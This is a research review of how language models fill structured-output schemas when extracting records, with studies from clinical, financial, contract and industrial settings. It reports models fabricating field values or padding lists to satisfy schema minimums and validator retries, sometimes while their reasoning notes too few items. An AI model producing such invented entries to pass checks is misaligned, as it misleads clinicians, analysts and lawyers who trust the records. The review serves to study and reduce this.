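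OpenAI warns in its guide that a model will always try to follow the schema and may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to it. The guide suggests instructing the model to return empty values in that case. Usman's results suggest that this instruction needs a schema that permits empty values.

If a schema field allows null and has a list of permitted values, null has to appear in both the type and the list. Developers can easily miss this. OpenAI's example of a required field that allows null is a temperature unit whose type is text or null, but whose only permitted values are "F" and "C". Under the JSON Schema standard, a value has to satisfy both rules, so null fails. If a developer copied this pattern for HER2, a separate validator would reject the null that the developer meant to allow.

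*Structured output generating meaningless data*, an April 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a similar failure with invoices. GPT-5.2 filled in a record from empty input, despite instructions in the prompt to leave the fields at their default values. The developers couldn't reproduce the problem when they called the model directly through the API, so the evidence is anecdotal.

### Instructions to fill every gap

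Some prompts tell the model to fill a required field even when the value is missing. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, built a benchmark at Apple for extracting records from images such as menus, charts and screenshots. Their prompt gives these rules for required fields that the model can't read from the image, unless the schema supplies its own default:

| Type of field | What the model should enter |
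|---|---|
| Fixed label | The first permitted label |
| Number | 0, or the nearest permitted value |
| True or false | false |
| Text | # |
| Date | 1 January 1970 |
| List with a minimum length | Exactly that many items, filled by the same rules |

The same prompt tells the model never to hallucinate values. Feng and colleagues evidently regard these entries as placeholders, and a reader could recognise "#" or a date in 1970 as one. But a zero, a "false" or the first label on a list looks like real data. In the pathology schema, the first permitted HER2 label is "positive", so under these rules a pending result would be recorded as positive, and a doctor might consider a drug that targets a protein the tumour doesn't carry.

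The rules make sense for a benchmark, which needs one predictable answer for every field. Feng and colleagues applied them both when producing the reference answers and when testing the models, so a model that follows them should receive credit. Copying such a prompt into a system that stores real records is dangerous.

Rules like these can also influence how models learn to fill in forms. Feng and colleagues used the same process to generate 114,000 training examples, and in one experiment they cut the reward for a record by a fifth if it broke the schema. Usman suggests that models fabricate because their training makes following a schema a strict requirement and admitting ignorance only a preference. SO-Bench shows how training could produce that imbalance, but it is not evidence of how companies trained the models Usman tested.

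### Padding a list to reach a minimum

A minimum list length creates the same conflict as a required field, but the model can resolve it with text from the source. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) describe an email that asks its recipient to estimate the time they would spend on certain work. The schema required at least three requests. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, returned the real request, a sentence explaining that the accounting group knew the figure would be a guess, and "Thanks, Alan".

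Barali and Paudel tested eight open models on 558 documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements, medical case reports and passages from novels. Each document contained zero to six items of the kind requested, and the researchers checked every document's list of correct items. They registered their hypotheses and methods before the full run. The main results cover documents with fewer correct items than the minimum, which was three or five.

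Without a minimum list length, 34.5% of the lists had more entries than the document had correct items. The share rose to 55.4% when the prompt included a schema with a minimum, and to 90.1% when constrained decoding enforced it. The last figure is expected, because the software almost rules out a shorter list.

Two comparisons show that the minimum caused the increase. Stating a maximum instead left the share of overlong lists almost unchanged, at 35.7%. And when a document already contained enough items, stating a minimum didn't lengthen the list. Barali and Paudel also found that, among cases where the model had returned the right number of entries without a minimum, adding a minimum made 35.2% of the lists too long, compared with 5.0% for a maximum.

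Most of the padding was misplaced values, like the background mentions in Qian's audit of threat reports. On a receipt with a single product, Qwen3.5-9B added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL" to the list of purchases. Some entries were fabricated. Ministral 3 14B correctly listed three drugs from a medical case report, then added a contrast agent and a sedative, both marked "if applicable", to reach five.

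When a minimum number of entries was stated, 46.6% of the extra entries appeared word for word in the document, so a check for exact matches in the source would remove only about half of the padding. The same check would also have rejected about a fifth of the correct entries, partly because the items from meetings were summaries rather than quotations.

#### How common the problem is

Minimums of three or five are rare in practice. Barali and Paudel examined 9,542 real schemas from JSONSchemaBench and found that 7.7% required at least one entry in a list of text items or objects, while only 0.3% required two or more. More typically, a schema requires at least one entry and the document has nothing to put in the list. With no minimum, models returned at least one entry for 34.9% of such documents. Stating a minimum of one in the prompt raised this to 42.3%, and enforcing it in the decoder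 raised it to 82.4%.

The study covered only open models. Six more, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ran on hosted services and also produced longer lists when a minimum was set. The evidence on closed models is mixed. In Usman's test, GPT-5.5 padded the list of complaints in only 3 of 20 tickets, but *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) found that some closed models follow a stated number very closely.

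Yang asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages and told them how many to expect. Raising the stated number by four, from two below the true count to two above it, made GPT and Claude models report 3.3 to 3.7 more errors on average. Two Gemini models barely changed their counts. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When told to expect six, it repeated that error and added five false ones, including four spaces that weren't in the text. The test had no schema or retries, but it shows that a stated count can lead a closed model to invent entries.

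### Sending short lists back

Barali and Paudel also tested a retry directly. Whenever a model returned a readable list shorter than the stated minimum, they sent it back once with the validation error, as many extraction libraries do. They ran this test five times with four models, using Ministral both on their own hardware and through Amazon's Bedrock service. The table covers the lists they sent back whose document contained fewer items than the minimum.

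| Model | Lists sent back | Too long before | Too long after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 639 | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 508 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 427 | 11.2% | 44.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B, own hardware | 419 | 21.5% | 81.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B, Bedrock | 405 | 21.7% | 81.5% |

A list is "too long" if it has more entries than the document has items. Such a list could still fall short of the schema's minimum, for example if it had two entries when the document had one item and the schema required three.

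For Qwen3.5-9B, the number of over-long lists rose from about 64 to 441. Retries affect only the lists that fail, so the effect on the whole set is smaller but still large. Combined with the model's other results, these figures imply that one round of retries would raise the share of over-long lists from about 43% to about 80% across all documents with too few items. A validator would record this as an improvement, because 73% of the lists sent back met the minimum after the retry.

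The test had no group of retries without an error message, but a separate check largely makes up for this. Barali and Paudel sent each model the same 300 prompts twice without any feedback. For the models in the table, the verdict on whether the list was too long changed in at most 1.3% of cases, so ordinary variation between calls can't explain the increase. The check doesn't show which part of the retry was responsible, and telling the model only that its list had failed might have had a smaller effect.

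Gemma 4 31B did somewhat better than the others. After the retry, 30% of its lists included a placeholder or a note that there were too few items, without too many other entries. A program that counts entries might count a placeholder as an item, so it would need to remove placeholders before storing the list.

In a separate test without retries, switching on step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of over-long lists from 43–47% to 81–83% when a minimum number of items was stated. In almost nine out of ten over-long lists, the model padded the list even though its reasoning contained a phrase acknowledging that the document had too few items.

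### Whether padding is just obedience

Barali and Paudel concede that the retry result is unsurprising, because the error message repeats the minimum and the model complies. One could go further and argue that padding isn't an error, since the developer asked for at least three entries and received them.

They reply that the prompt's instruction to list all the requests in the email conflicted with the schema, which set a minimum number of entries. They give priority to the instruction because it concerns the document at hand, whereas a developer writes the schema once, before seeing the documents. They add that if the minimum took priority, any filler would count as correct, including invented entries.

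The reply is persuasive for databases, because someone who searches for requests and finds "Thanks, Alan" has a false record, regardless of why the model added it. But the objection matters for choosing a remedy. If models pad mainly because they are following instructions, changing the instructions should help more than switching to a more capable model. The results partly support this, since most of the models returned shorter lists when the prompt explicitly allowed fewer items.

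### Remedies and their costs

Barali and Paudel measured several remedies without retries. The first column of the table gives the share of over-long lists for documents with fewer items than the minimum, and the second gives the share of correct items that the model missed. The second column is less certain because a program matched the entries to the correct items.

| What the model received | Too long | Correct items missed |
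|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Stated minimum | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Stated minimum and "fewer is fine" | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Enforced minimum | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Enforced minimum and "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

#### Dropping the requirement

Removing a minimum that appears only in the prompt seems to do no harm, because models missed about as many correct items with it as without it. Removing an enforced minimum loses some correct items, because the longer lists it produced included about half of those that models otherwise missed. A team that reviews every entry by hand might accept the padding in exchange for these items, but a team that stores entries without review shouldn't.

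The equivalent for HER2 is to make the field optional. The validator would then accept a record without it, and the loop would have no error to return. But the validator would also accept a record in which the model had overlooked a stated result. OpenAI's structured outputs don't allow optional fields, because they require every field.

#### Adding an escape value

With an escape value such as "N/A", a model must still answer but can do so honestly. This worked well for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in Usman's test, but much less well for open models. When Barali and Paudel allowed "N/A" in their lists, half of the outputs were still too long, and the two smallest models padded over 80% of theirs.

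Models can also overuse an escape value. With an enforced minimum, allowing "N/A" cut Ministral 3 14B's share of over-long lists from 97.2% to 24.3%, the best result of the eight models. But the share of correct items it missed rose from 9.9% to 29.4%. Developers therefore need to test an escape value both on documents that contain the answer and on documents that don't.

Scoring also has to reward models for returning null when the source doesn't contain a value. The larger *ExtractBench* from LlamaIndex (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues) gives full credit for null when the document leaves a field blank, and an invented value there lowers both precision and recall. Under SO-Bench's rules, by contrast, the reference answer for a required label that the image doesn't show should be a placeholder, so null would count as a mistake.

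#### Saying that fewer is fine

The "fewer is fine" remedy adds one sentence to the prompt: "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones", where k is the minimum. It reduced the share of over-long lists to slightly below the share with no minimum. But models missed almost a quarter of the correct items, compared with about a sixth without a minimum. The added sentence seems to have led them to stop early.

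The effect also varied between models. Qwen3.5-27B still produced over-long lists 42.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% with no minimum. Kimi K3 and three other large hosted models also returned longer lists than they did without a minimum.

#### Giving the model a way to refuse

In Usman's ticket test, Opus 4.8 returned a small JSON object of its own, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, instead of filling in the required fields or refusing in prose. The reply broke the schema, but a program could read it. Another design would permit such replies by letting the schema accept either a complete record or a refusal with a reason. OpenAI's service doesn't allow this choice at the top level of a schema, so the two alternatives would have to go inside a field.

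Refusing the whole record suits tickets with no transcript, where the model can't answer anything. It works less well for the pathology report, because it would discard the tumour size, the margin and the oestrogen-receptor result along with HER2.

#### Changing the retry message

The remaining option is to keep the retry but let the model stand by its first answer. For the email with one request, the message could be:

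```text
requests: your list has 1 entry. The usual minimum is 3.
Read the email again and add any requests you missed.
Do not add text that asks for nothing.
If there are no more requests, return the same list.
```

Barali and Paudel didn't test a retry message that allows fewer items. Such a message would achieve little on its own, because if the model returned the same list, the validator would reject it again and send another error. The program therefore has to accept an unchanged list after one retry and mark it as shorter than expected. For HER2, it could also accept "not stated" and store null, even if the original schema has no such label.

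The retry would still have a purpose, because the model may have overlooked something on its first attempt. It might also avoid some of the downside of "fewer is fine", since the model would get that permission only after searching the document once. The program could keep the entries from the first list and require a quotation for each new one. But the model could still quote "Thanks, Alan", so a critic or a person would have to judge whether each new entry was a request.

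## Results in medicine, finance, law and industry

Many of the retry experiments described so far used small tasks or problems outside extraction. Researchers in medicine, finance and law have tried critics and feedback loops on real documents, but few ran the same extractor with and without the loop.

### Early medical systems

Gero and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, had a model check its own extractions by looking for missed items, then quoting the text behind each item, and finally deleting unsupported items. Accuracy rose on several clinical tasks, and the quotations made the results easier for people to audit.

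A simpler alternative to a separate critic agent is to put the check in the extraction prompt. *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025) tested this on one field, the onset of a patient's symptoms. F1 rose from 0.86 to 0.94 when the prompt included a verification step.

In *Large multimodal model-based standardisation of pathology reports with confidence*, Alzaid, Pergola and colleagues (2024) used a separate validator to check the extracted answers. GPT-4-Turbo served as both extractor and validator for 11 fields of colorectal cancer reports. The extractor answered 20 times per field, and the program kept the most common answer. The validator then judged that answer ten times, each time returning a verdict, a confidence score and a correction if it disagreed. The program averaged five measures of agreement and confidence into one score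 per field. Each report therefore required 330 generated responses.

On 240 reports labelled by hand, accuracy ranged from 61% to 99%, depending on the field. One of the weaker fields recorded whether any tumour remained after surgery. When a report didn't mention this, the model tended to enter "R0", meaning none remained, even though the prompt offered "Not Available". These fabricated values had low confidence scores, so a threshold could have withheld many of them. The scores were less useful in other fields. A correct lymph node status scored higher than an incorrect one 93% of the time, but a correct count of cancerous nodes scored higher than an incorrect one only 66% of the time. The accuracy figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the validator added.

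### Warning signs of bowel cancer in clinical notes

*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest medical comparison of an extractor with and without a feedback loop. The study used 578 notes on 326 patients under 50 at a public health system in Dallas. Llama 3.1 8B was used to identify whether each note showed that the patient had each of six symptoms that can indicate bowel cancer, or a family history of the disease. A clinician labelled the 4,033 combinations of note and finding, 702 of them as "yes".

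In the loop, a verifier first uses text matching to compare the quotation behind each "yes" with the note. It then asks a language model whether the quotation supports that finding. For each "no", it searches the note for mentions that the extractor overlooked. A refiner receives the list of problems and the full note, and proposes a new answer. If it proposes "yes" without a genuine quotation, the program changes the answer to "no". The loop ends when the verifier accepts the answer, the answer stops changing, or five rounds have passed.

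| | Extractor alone | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 76.4% | 84.9% |
| Recall | 70.5% | 70.2% |
| False findings (derived) | 153 | 88 |
| Missed findings (derived) | 207 | 209 |

The loop removed about 42% of the false findings, with no clear change in the number missed. It corrected 98 labels, about 27% of the wrong ones, and made 35 correct labels wrong, just under 1% of the right ones. At those rates, corrections and new errors would balance if the extractor started with an error rate of about 3.4%. Its actual starting rate was 8.9%, well above that level.

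The benefit depended on the symptom. For abdominal pain, rectal pain and rectal bleeding, the loop corrected 84 labels and introduced 18 errors. For diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss, where the extractor's precision was already around 90%, it corrected 7 labels and introduced 15 errors. A developer could reasonably switch the loop off for those three symptoms.

The extractor quoted real text that didn't support its answer far more often than it invented a quotation. Of the 367 answers that the verifier sent back, 222 failed the check on clinical meaning, while only 8 had a quotation that didn't match the note. In one case, the extractor reported abdominal pain but cited an accurately quoted sentence about rectal bleeding. The counts come from the verifier's own flags, but the difference is large enough to suggest that checking only whether quotations appeared in the note would have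 missed most of these errors.

The loop was much less successful with omissions. The verifier flagged 189 "no" answers for overlooking evidence, but the number of missed findings didn't fall. Hooman and colleagues also tried reviewing 571 "no" answers that the model had been uncertain about. This recovered 5 of the 53 missed findings among them and added 35 false ones.

The study did not compare the loop with a plain retry, so some of the gain could have come from a second reading of the note. The extractor was also a small model from 2024. A rule-based program, medspaCy with ConText, had almost the same precision as the loop (84.6%) but found only 61.3% of the findings.

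### Clinical-trial publications

*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) had less success with a more capable extractor. The system fills 133 columns from each published trial of treatments for advanced prostate cancer. Two agents, both running Qwen3.6-27B, extract the values separately, one by reading the whole publication and the other by searching for relevant pages. A third agent extracts the values again and then chooses between the candidates, with help from a verifier that rereads the cited pages.

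The full system scored 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for a single pass and 92.3% for the search agent alone. The extra agents and verifier didn't improve on the best extractor's score, but they provided a checked source for nearly every value.

Ahuja and colleagues also tested a stricter rule that accepted a value only if the verifier's own reading reproduced it. Of the values removed because the verifier rejected them, 53% were correct. The verifier's readings corrected 0.26% of all cells and introduced errors into 0.34%. When the readings served only as advice to the third agent, they corrected 0.38% and again introduced errors into 0.34%. When the verifier missed a value that was there, the strict rule left it out.

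### Radiology, pathology and drug safety

Comparisons of extraction with and without a critic are hard to find for radiology and pathology reports. Jain and colleagues extracted receptor results from breast cancer reports without a critic. Their program entered "not reported" whenever the model left a field out, so users of the records can't tell a failed extraction from a test with no result.

*Swin-Qwen3* describes a system that writes radiology reports from images, a task related to extraction, and has several agents verify the text. The system's hallucination rate was 61.2%, against 61.1% for the baseline models. This shows that adding verification agents doesn't always reduce hallucination, but it doesn't predict how a critic would perform in extraction, because a report written from an image is harder to check than values copied from text.

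For surgical records, an ordinary program can catch some fabrications without a critic. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* found that GPT-5 invented procedure codes about as often as it misused real ones. Checking against the official list would catch the invented codes, but someone has to read the operative report to catch a real code used for the wrong procedure.

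Drug-safety reports describe suspected side effects in free text. *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a US Food and Drug Administration pilot that compared two extractors but did not test the effect of adding a feedback loop. BioBERT, a small model trained on about 640 labelled reports, had an F1 score of 0.54, while Llama 4, given only a prompt, scored 0.42. Llama also often gave the wrong positions for the text it extracted, which makes its output harder to audit. The researchers recommend that people keep the final decision.

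### Two models that criticise each other

Al-Dabet, Turaev and Zaki (2026), in *Abnormal head movements in neurological conditions*, used two extractors as each other's critics to build a dataset from the medical literature. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each extracted a record from every paper, covering its patient groups, their head movements and any measurements. Each model then scored the other's record on six criteria and suggested corrections. Both revised their records, for up to three rounds in total. The program stopped early if the scores were high enough or had stopped improving. For each paper, it kept the record with the better final score, which was GPT-5.1's for 64% of the papers.

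The critics received only the JSON record and an identifier, not the papers, so they could notice a contradiction or an implausible number but couldn't check whether a value was in the source. Completeness still counted for a quarter of the final score, so a record with an invented patient group could have scored higher than a faithful one.

Al-Dabet and colleagues measured agreement between the models using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for the type of study and 0.57 for the type of head movement. The models' lists of head symptoms overlapped by only 29% on average. High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because different models often make the same mistakes.

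In a more informative manual check, one of the researchers compared 112 records from 40 papers with the originals and found 93.6% precision and 91.7% recall. Precision was lowest, at 70.4%, for the frequency of head movements. The models tended to assign frequencies reported for a whole cohort, or cited from other literature, to a particular subgroup. Such a value looks plausible in the record, so a critic needs the paper to detect the error. The check covered only the final records, so it can't show whether the exchange of criticism had improved them.

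*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Scientific Information Extraction* (Schneider, Maitra and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler exchange in which three models saw each other's answers and could revise their own. Correctness rose to a perfect 1.00 for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's score for following instructions also fell, from 1.00 to 0.60. The test used a single publication, so these changes could be specific to that publication.

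### When the reference labels are wrong

All of these comparisons depend on the accuracy of the reference labels. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors such labels can contain, using German notes on 100 patients who had received radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Llama 3.1 8B extracted 61 fields per patient by majority vote over five answers.

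A medical physicist checked the values that hospital staff had routinely entered for the ten patients in the test set and found that about 7.5% needed correction. The model matched the corrected labels in 83.8% of fields, so it was less accurate than the staff. Even a perfect extractor would have scored only about 92.5% against the staff's original entries.

Errors in the labels can also make correct values look fabricated. Nachbar and colleagues didn't check every label for the other 90 patients, but they did investigate one field, the date on which a doctor had assessed how well the patient could manage daily activities. For 24 patients, the model gave a date where the staff had left the field blank, and each of these counted as a mismatch. The notes contained an assessment date for 23 of the 24, and the model had it right for 14.

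With labels like these, a loop would score lower for recovering values the staff had overlooked, and a critic would score higher for deleting them. When a loop changes accuracy by only a few points, researchers should therefore have someone check a sample of the disputed values against the documents.

### Financial filings

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing* (Kulkarni and Kulkarni, 2026) compared a fixed sequence of extraction steps with a self-correcting loop. In the loop, a verifier checked formats, sums and supporting text, and returned its criticism for up to three rounds of correction. Both systems extracted 25 fields, such as revenue and executive pay, from 10,000 SEC filings. The reference labels came from the companies' machine-readable data and from 12 qualified annotators.

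With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of five older models, F1 rose from 0.903 to 0.943. The share of filings with every field correct rose from 64.8% to 75.8%, and the cost per filing rose from $0.19 to $0.43. A cheaper design that retried only low-confidence fields reached an F1 of 0.929 at $0.26 per filing. F1 doesn't show whether the improvement came from removing invented figures, moving misplaced ones or finding missing ones.

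There are two reasons to treat these results with caution. The average filing in the dataset has about 111,000 tokens. At Claude's listed price, reading it once would cost about $0.33, well above the $0.19 reported for the whole sequence of steps. The system may have sent the model only part of each filing, but according to its description, every agent received all the context accumulated so far. The loop also improved all five models by surprisingly similar amounts, between 3.8 and 4.4 points, although the weakest began with almost twice as many errors as the strongest.

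In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested critics without a feedback loop on answers to financial questions. In their system, a language model identifies the figures and periods behind an answer. Ordinary code then checks them against the filing, and the system accepts the answer, rejects it or abstains. One of the benchmarks included XBRL data, in which companies label each reported figure with its meaning, period and unit. On that benchmark, the system made the right decision in 97.0% of the cases where it didn't abstain, and accepted only one wrong answer. A language model acting as judge was right in 58.0% of cases and tended to reject correct answers.

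The rules' advantage was smaller on two benchmarks where the only evidence was a passage and a table, which suggests that much of the advantage came from the XBRL data. A company that already has such data for a field may not need a language model to extract that field, but the data can be a strong check on related figures that aren't labelled.

Guan and colleagues also had a language model classify 190 wrong answers from financial agents. It attributed 76% to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only 1% to faulty arithmetic or accounting. In one example, an agent looked up total income instead of income from continuing operations and reported that Walmart's foreign income had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Checking sums, which helps with invoices, would miss most errors of this kind.

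### Contracts

In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) used CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts in which experts have marked 41 types of clause. They first tested four models without a critic. The table converts the models' error rates into the average number of errors per contract, assuming that each contract contains about 13 of the 41 clause types, as the published figures imply.

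| Model | Clauses invented (derived) | Clauses missed (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The models that invented the fewest clauses also missed the most real ones. A critic that only deletes doubtful clauses could cause the same trade-off, as the critics in the BioRED study did.

Yadav and Gurugubelli then added a debate to Gemma 4 26B on 120 of the contracts. A sceptic questions each extraction, and a supporter defends it using only quotations from the contract. If the sceptic finds that the model has extracted the wrong clause, the system repeats the extraction, but only once. A verifier searches the contract independently, and a judge makes the final decision. The debate lasts at most two rounds.

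The system adds a clause only if the verifier finds it and the debate ends in agreement. It can't delete a clause that the verifier has confirmed is present. The rules are unequal because most models in the first experiment invented clauses more often than they missed them.

The debate cut the number of invented clauses by 45%. The researchers had deliberately chosen the model with the worst baseline performance, so it had the most errors to remove. A better extractor might gain less. The researchers used the experts' labels to judge which clauses were invented, so a real clause that the experts overlooked would count as invented.

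*A Few Good Clauses* (2026) extracts 26 fields from contracts in a single call, without a critic. It requires a verbatim passage for each answer, which a lawyer can then check.

### Shift logs at an industrial site

Copying values with code can work when a feedback loop is unlikely to help, as in Microsoft's prototype for summarising shift logs. The prototype's output was always valid JSON but never met the data contract. The engineers found that over half of the output fields held values already in the log, including times, identifiers and the operators' own descriptions. In the new version, code copies those fields, and the model only decides which section an entry belongs in and supplies the classifications that need judgement. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the program keeps the one from the log and records the discrepancy.

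Copying the known fields raised the share of summaries that met the contract from 0% to 47%. The engineers then compared the failures with the logs and found that in every failing shift, the required sections were empty because the operator had recorded no system conditions. They changed the code to write an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing. This raised compliance to 73% and then 100%.

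A retry message saying that a section was empty could have led the model to invent an event. The explicit entry works as an escape value, and code supplies it without asking the model again. But the entry can also hide an omission. If the model overlooks a pending task in the handover note, the summary will state that the system reviewed the note and identified no follow-up, and compliance will still be 100%. The test used only 15 synthetic logs and measured whether the sections had content, not whether the model's judgements were right.

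### What human reviewers see and catch

When a loop can't settle a value, it usually passes the value to a person. Hooman and colleagues' system did this for 61 of the 4,033 answers, or 1.5%. Fifty-nine were still unresolved after five rounds, and the refiner had failed on the other two. The final output still contained about 297 errors, so reviewers who saw only those 61 answers would have missed most of them.

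Ahuja and colleagues send a value to a person for review if the two extraction agents disagree or the verifier can't reproduce it. The reviewer sees the three candidate values, the system's verdict on each, the verifier's own reading and the relevant page with the evidence highlighted. The queue contains 15.6% of all cells and 40% of the errors. About 27% of the queued cells are wrong, so a reviewer checks almost four cells to find one error.

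Reviewing the queue would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for reviewing the same number of randomly chosen cells. These figures assume that reviewers correct every error and introduce none. If they corrected 80% of the errors and wrongly changed 5% of the correct cells they reviewed, reviewing the queue would raise accuracy to about 94%.

Real reviewers make mistakes, as the routine entries in the radiotherapy study show, and they also disagree. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), two radiologists independently judged a system's output on 45 reports. They agreed that it had raised a false alarm about a mismatch in 5 reports and disagreed about 3 more. They also disagreed in 15 reports about whether the system had rated the severity correctly. If specialists can't agree on a field, sending it to one of them will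 produce an answer that may be wrong.

Reviewers may also accept a wrong value because the system shows it alongside a highlighted quotation. Ahuja and colleagues guard against a similar risk in their verifier, which receives the candidate value but must work out its own answer from the cited pages before comparing the two. They don't require this of human reviewers. A team could measure the effect by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

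### The cost of a false value and of a missing one

The right balance between retrying, withholding and reviewing depends on what each kind of error does to the person using the record.

| Documents | False value | Missing value |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on possible bowel cancer | An unnecessary referral or colonoscopy | A delayed diagnosis |
| Drug-safety reports | A false suspicion about a drug | A side effect that reviewers overlook |
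| Company filings | A decision based on a wrong figure | Time spent looking up the figure |
| Contracts | Reliance on a liability limit that doesn't exist | An exception that the lawyer never sees |
| Shift logs | Time spent on a fault that doesn't exist | A fault that the next crew doesn't know about |

A missing value does less harm when the user can see it is missing. An analyst who finds no revenue figure will look it up, because every company reports one, but a lawyer who finds no non-compete clause may conclude that the contract doesn't contain one. Withholding doubtful values therefore suits most financial fields better than contract clauses, unless the record distinguishes "not found" from "found but doubtful".

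Yes/no fields leave even less room to withhold an answer. When Hooman and colleagues' refiner can't support a "yes", the program records "no", which a doctor may read as evidence that the patient doesn't have the symptom. In their test, the loop removed 65 false findings and caused two more to be missed, a net benefit unless a missed finding does more than 30 times as much harm as a false one. But the increase in missed findings is uncertain. At the unfavourable end of the study's confidence interval, it would be about 13, or one for every five false findings removed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the patients with missed findings have cancer and whether anyone will read their notes again.
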